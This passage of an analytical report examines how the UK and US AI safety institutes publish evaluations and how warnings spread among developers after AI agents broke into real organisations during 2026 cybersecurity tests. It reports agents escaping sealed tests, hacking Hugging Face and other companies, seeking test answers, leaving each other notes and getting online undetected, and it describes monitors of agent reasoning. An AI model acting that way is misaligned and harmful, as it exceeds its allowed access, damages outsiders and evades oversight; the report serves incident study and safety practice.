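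CAISI has published no full evaluation of an American model since that of o1 in December 2024, six months before its change of name, so this gap began well before the halt of June 2026. The halt was also incomplete. In late July, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. American officials evidently tolerated the publication of this result, perhaps because it concerned a Chinese model and reflected well on American ones.

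CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then it had published five, or about one in eight. The fraction is rough because CAISI did not define an evaluation. It may have counted each DeepSeek model separately, or counted biology and cybersecurity tests of the same model as separate evaluations. But by any plausible count, CAISI left most of its evaluations unpublished, even when nobody had ordered it to be silent.

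AISI also publishes only part of its work. The AI minister said in April 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 models. Its published evaluations up to then cover about 18, assuming none of the seven models in the cyber-range study appears in another evaluation. Five of the 18 were code-named after colours. AISI probably publishes a larger share of its work than CAISI does, but the comparison is inexact because AISI's figure counts models and CAISI's counts evaluations.

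Most of these reports are also about what models can do, so they help competitors very little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports, for example, that in AISI's tests GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level cyber tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. Anthropic could learn from this that OpenAI had caught up, but not how either company's safeguards might fail.

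### Money and staff

AISI has much more funding than CAISI. Transformer puts it at "almost six times" CAISI's, while the Associated Press, in a story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. The two ratios are compatible if only the first counts CAISI's loan. AISI's £66 million a year is worth about $86 million to $89 million at $1.30 to $1.35 to the pound. That is a little under six times CAISI's $15 million with the loan, and between eight and nine times its $10 million without it.

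AISI's larger staff helps explain why it can publish on flattery, fraud and protein models as well as hacking. It can also carry out follow-ups like the one on Mythos 5, which took six named researchers and many simulated runs. A team of CAISI's size would have to give up other work to do the same.

Money is a good explanation for the difference in breadth between the two institutes, but it doesn't explain why one of them was ordered to stop. The table shows that CAISI published more evaluations of particular models than AISI in the second half of 2025, even though it was the smaller institute. A year later AISI was publishing more than CAISI, mainly because its own output had grown, and CAISI's budget had not collapsed in the meantime.

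### Political control and home companies

AISI is not independent of politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer describes such ties as a source of influence, and notes that AISI contributes to regulation and works with other agencies. CAISI's experience suggests that closeness to power can also harm a testing body, so closeness alone can't explain why one goes silent. The British government had publicly committed itself to AISI's reports, with ministers quoted in the press releases, while some White House officials saw CAISI as a competitor for control of AI policy.

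No law protects the British arrangement, and a minister who disliked AISI's findings could probably tell it to stop publishing, much as Cairncross and others told CAISI. There is no sign that any minister has tried. A change of government, or a finding that embarrassed an important investor, would test AISI's freedom better than anything that happened in 2026.

Britain may also find openness easier because most of the companies whose failures AISI describes are foreign. CAISI was most open about Chinese models, and AISI named Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, is the obvious test of this idea. None of the AISI posts in the table has a Google model in its title, and the October study included only Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI could be protecting a local company, but the October study has a simpler explanation, which is that the incident behind it involved Mythos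 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seven models in the cyber-range study may also have included one of Google's.

The idea has another weakness. AISI depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, and the British government wants their investment, so AISI also has reasons not to offend them. It named their models anyway, in one case within a week of discovering the incident. OpenAI responded by thanking AISI and announcing plans to bring together national institutes, independent testers and other AI companies to discuss safer testing. At least in this case, AISI named a company's model without losing its relationship with the company.

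### American limits on British access

AISI can publish only on models it can test, and in 2026 the US government twice interfered with access to them. The first time was in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that some of the president's advisers then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Any effect of the export controls on AISI was over within weeks. AISI was running Mythos 5 with the cyber filters off by 25 July, and it mentions no earlier interruption. It had published an evaluation of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities in April, but it published no separate one for Mythos 5 that summer. The export controls might be the reason, but they aren't needed to explain the gap, since AISI didn't publish one for GPT-5.6 Sol either and, after the incident, cut off its own staff's access to the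 most capable models.

The second interference, in September, probably did more harm. At the White House's request, developers kept new models from AISI for 17 days, so AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI had the model by October, since Järviniemi and colleagues included it among their eight models and had access to its full written reasoning. The restriction therefore delayed AISI's findings rather than preventing them. But if AISI had found a flaw before release, Anthropic could have fixed it before customers encountered it, and a warning to OpenAI or Google would have been most useful then.

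## The agent break-ins of 2026 as a test of whether warnings travelled

In the spring and summer of 2026, models from four American developers broke into real organisations during cybersecurity tests that should have stayed contained. Several of the break-ins had the same cause and happened weeks or months apart, so a warning after the first might have prevented some of the others. The developers say they knew of none before late July, mainly because nobody had noticed the early cases. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the other three developers learned of the wider problem within about ten days, through OpenAI's public statement and a private testing firm.

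### Two dates for each break-in

The earliest known cases date from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models mostly treated the open internet as part of a simulation and got into the systems of three real organisations. Google's cases followed in May, when its Gemini model entered three companies' systems with passwords it had guessed or found online. Anthropic's April date rules out the suggestion in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* that Gemini's break-ins may have been the first.

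In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July. OpenAI had a second case in tests run by Irregular, an Israeli firm that checks unreleased models for several developers.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model also changed that company's internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's confirmation to 5 August, a day earlier than eWeek does.

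| Case | Break-in | Developer found out | How it found out | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | Its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| Google | May | Late July | Irregular told it | By 19 September |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Its own alert, then comparing evidence with Hugging Face | 21 July |
| OpenAI in Irregular's tests | By late July | About 29 July | Irregular told it | 4 August |
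| Meta | By late July | Late July | Irregular told it | 5 August |

"By late July" is an inference from Irregular's statement that it had told every developer concerned by then.

### How the warning passed from company to company

Hugging Face was the first to go public, announcing on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files that its own agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that it had come across the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

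Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review it began two days later, on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had identified all three break-ins, the oldest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months.

Anthropic managed this with very little information. OpenAI did not name the program through which its agents had escaped until 28 July, and the name would not have helped, since Claude had used an internet connection that someone had left open. Anthropic needed only the idea that a model might have got online during a test, because it had the records of 141,006 test runs to search. A description of a symptom can be enough for a second developer to find a similar problem if it has good records and is willing to search them, but repairing a safeguard usually takes more information.

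On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the victims. Irregular then notified its other customers. OpenAI's account of its own case in Irregular's tests starts on 29 July, and Google also heard before the end of the month. Calcalist reports that Meta learned of its break-in only when Irregular told it.

This is the clearest example so far of a lesson passing through all four steps, from the discovery of a failure to a second developer hearing about it. The process took about a week, and little about it was public at the time. Google's part became public only because journalists asked about it, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Some private warnings from the institutes may also have gone unrecorded.

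On 30 July, Anthropic also publicly urged other developers to review their tests. By then Irregular had probably told most of the developers affected by this fault, but the appeal could still reach companies that used other contractors or ran their own tests.

In these accounts, AISI discovered only the misbehaviour in its own July exercise, and reported it to OpenAI. The companies attribute the other discoveries to OpenAI's disclosure, Irregular or their own monitoring. CyberScoop quotes AISI as saying that internet access was standard in its cyber tests, so AISI was poorly placed to warn anyone about open internet connections.

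### One contractor, several customers

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains the shared fault. It had built a scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company, and the name its engineers invented for the company turned out to match a real internet domain. Because the test environment was connected to the internet, some models attacked the real domain, even though their instructions included the addresses of the simulated one.

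Anthropic reports that its three break-ins happened in three different scenarios, and the matching name explains only one of them. In the second, Claude published a malicious software package in a public registry, and in the third it scanned about 9,000 targets before finding a weak one. All three depended on the open connection. Irregular's statement that all the later disclosures concern a single issue, which began in one scenario, is therefore too simple for Anthropic's cases. A developer that took it literally might check the names in its scenarios but forget to check whether its tests were isolated.

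The companies also describe the open connection differently. Calcalist quotes Meta as blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic describes a misunderstanding with Irregular and says it is making repairs as if the responsibility were its own. Irregular sometimes leaves internet access on deliberately, because real attackers have it. It now plans to work with its customers to document each test's set-up and assumptions, which suggests that each side had been unsure what the other expected.

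A contractor shared by several developers sees many more tests than any one of them, so it is more likely to hold evidence of a rare failure. Irregular says the break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's figures are similar, at six bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At that average rate, a developer with 10,000 runs would have about a 65% chance of seeing no bad runs. This calculation is rough because four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from the same scenario.

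The evidence did not help until someone looked for it. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours. The break-ins usually came after hundreds of steps, in logs already full of attacks because the models are supposed to attack. Ordinary monitoring tools would flag almost everything. But Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* cites experts who thought monitoring could have caught the connection to the internet in time to stop the tests. They seem right, because noticing traffic to an outside address is much easier than judging whether an attack is legitimate. Having records from several companies' models would likewise be of little use to an institute whose staff don't have time to read them.

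Sharing a contractor also has a serious disadvantage. Because several competing developers used the same firm, one mistake in choosing a company name led their models to attack real companies. If each had built its own tests, that mistake would have affected only one developer.

Irregular also had customers to protect. It says it timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", without naming them. But Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, an interview about the report with Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo, mentions only Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as having disclosed cases. Google confirmed its cases later. Irregular had told Google in July, so it knew of a fourth affected customer and did not mention it. Sharing the fault without naming the company gave Irregular's customers most of what they needed.

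Irregular's customers do not seem to have punished it for what it told them. Globes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with the company and supported its review. They may have stayed because they had few alternatives.

### Who knew, and when

People can learn a lesson late because nobody has noticed the failure, because someone knows about it and keeps it private, or because an institute knows and cannot pass it on. For the months before late July, the dates mostly support the first explanation.

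Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins either. Outsiders cannot verify some of this, but it fits what the companies did next. Anthropic stopped its tests within hours of seeing the first suspicious records and told Irregular four days later. If either company had noticed the connection in April, it would probably have closed it, and Gemini could not have used it in May.

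OpenAI's case is more complicated because some of its staff saw early signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about related activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the same agents brought down a server in early July, the people leading the response did not understand what the message board meant. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online again.

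Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. That failure fits the second explanation only loosely. OpenAI's staff knew part of the lesson but didn't pass it to their own leaders, so nobody could decide whether to tell Anthropic or Google.

OpenAI was much quicker to report the part of the problem it recognised. On 5 July it found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and on 6 July it reported the flaw they had used to the program's maker, JFrog. Security staff have long reported flaws in code to the companies that can fix them, and the government's new clearinghouse would suit such reports. They had no similar practice of reporting that agents were leaving each other notes and finding ways to get online.

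An earlier public notice might have helped a good deal. Agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May, eight weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI had announced this at the time, Anthropic could have searched its records and found the April cases sooner. Irregular could also have closed the connection before some of the later tests. But a small breach inside OpenAI would have alarmed competitors less than an attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic might not have stopped other work to search its records.

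Google is the best example of a company that knew about the break-ins and did not tell the public. It learned of them in late July and confirmed them about seven weeks later. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think public disclosure was required. According to Gulf News, Google pointed out that no damage had occurred and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers report weaknesses to the affected organisation. Google also told the three companies and federal authorities.

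That is a reasonable way to treat the victims. Competitors also missed little about the open connection, since Irregular had warned its customers and Anthropic had published. But they missed a possible lesson from Gemini's behaviour. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the systems were real, whereas Anthropic's Opus 4.7 recognised this in four runs and carried on in all of them. If Google knows what in Gemini's training made the difference, the answer would be useful to Anthropic. Google did not disclose which version of Gemini was involved, so outsiders can't check the claim or compare the models fairly. Anthropic's newest model also stopped by itself, and Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

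The third explanation has the least support. An institute could have held back a warning about the April and May break-ins only if it had known about them before the developers and Irregular did. AISI made its own incident public within a week of discovering it. The halt on CAISI's publications may have kept something from the public in August, particularly if CAISI was among the federal authorities that Google told. But Anthropic had already published the main lesson by then.

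The institutes' narrower remit is also a poor explanation for these cases. Both had cybersecurity among their priorities, and that includes an agent hacking a real company during a test. To catch the problem earlier, they would have needed access to the records of tests inside OpenAI and Irregular, which a pre-deployment evaluation of a finished model does not provide.

### What the companies' reports gave competitors

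The developers' own reports are more useful to rivals than the early news of the break-ins was. Anthropic lists several precautions that it and Irregular could have taken, including checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs during it, and reading more of the transcripts afterwards. It also thinks Claude would probably have stayed offline if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope, and AISI's later simulations of OpenAI's models partly support this. Anthropic promised to release a lightly edited transcript of one break-in and was arranging for METR to review all of them.

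OpenAI's reports of 26 August give more detail on the causes. The test that led to the attack on Hugging Face had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not succeed by permitted means kept looking for other ways, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar cheating. A team at Google could check how many of its own test tasks are impossible and give its agents an acceptable way to give up.

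OpenAI also said that automated monitors now read its agents' written reasoning, and that staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they would catch future incidents, because OpenAI worked on them with this one in mind and a new kind of failure might look different.

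These reports describe a failure, suggest causes and propose repairs. The institutes' publications seldom did all three for a single failure. The repairs are largely untested. Both companies published after their models had attacked outsiders, when it would have been difficult to say nothing. OpenAI did not publish the warning signs of May and June while they were still an internal matter. Meta promised a full report on its case once it had completed its review.

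### Routes outside the institutes

Irregular wants to make sharing like that of late July more routine. It plans a public white paper on how to run cybersecurity tests safely, and proposes that companies agree in advance on how to exchange evidence such as transcripts. Nevo told Calcalist that the firm was working with developers on tools to prevent such damage. The white paper could reach every developer, including those that don't use Irregular. An agreement on transcripts would be more useful to its members, who could see how another company's model had reasoned before an attack, but it would leave out companies that hadn't signed.

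The White House accord of September 2026 provides for meetings on best practice. These would suit the general lessons of the break-ins, such as sealing test environments and stating what is in scope, better than an urgent warning. Irregular needed about two days to get from Anthropic's message to OpenAI, and a developer in the same position could not wait for the next meeting. Companies might also discuss a precaution in front of competitors but not the failure that led them to take it, so the others would not learn why it matters.

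The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act relies instead on incident reporting. A report can include the facts of a particular failure, which a meeting on best practice may not, but rival developers may not receive them. Google says it told federal authorities about Gemini, yet Meta and OpenAI still learned of their own cases from Irregular. To spread lessons, the agency that receives a report would have to remove the company's secrets and send the rest to other developers, much as Irregular did informally.

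The definition of an incident would matter just as much. A rule covering only harm to outsiders would have required a report of the attack on Hugging Face, but not of the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May. A broader rule might have led to a report of the message board if the staff who saw it had recognised it as reportable. No reporting rule would have revealed Anthropic's April break-ins before Anthropic searched its records, so a requirement to review test records regularly would probably have helped more in that case than a requirement to report.
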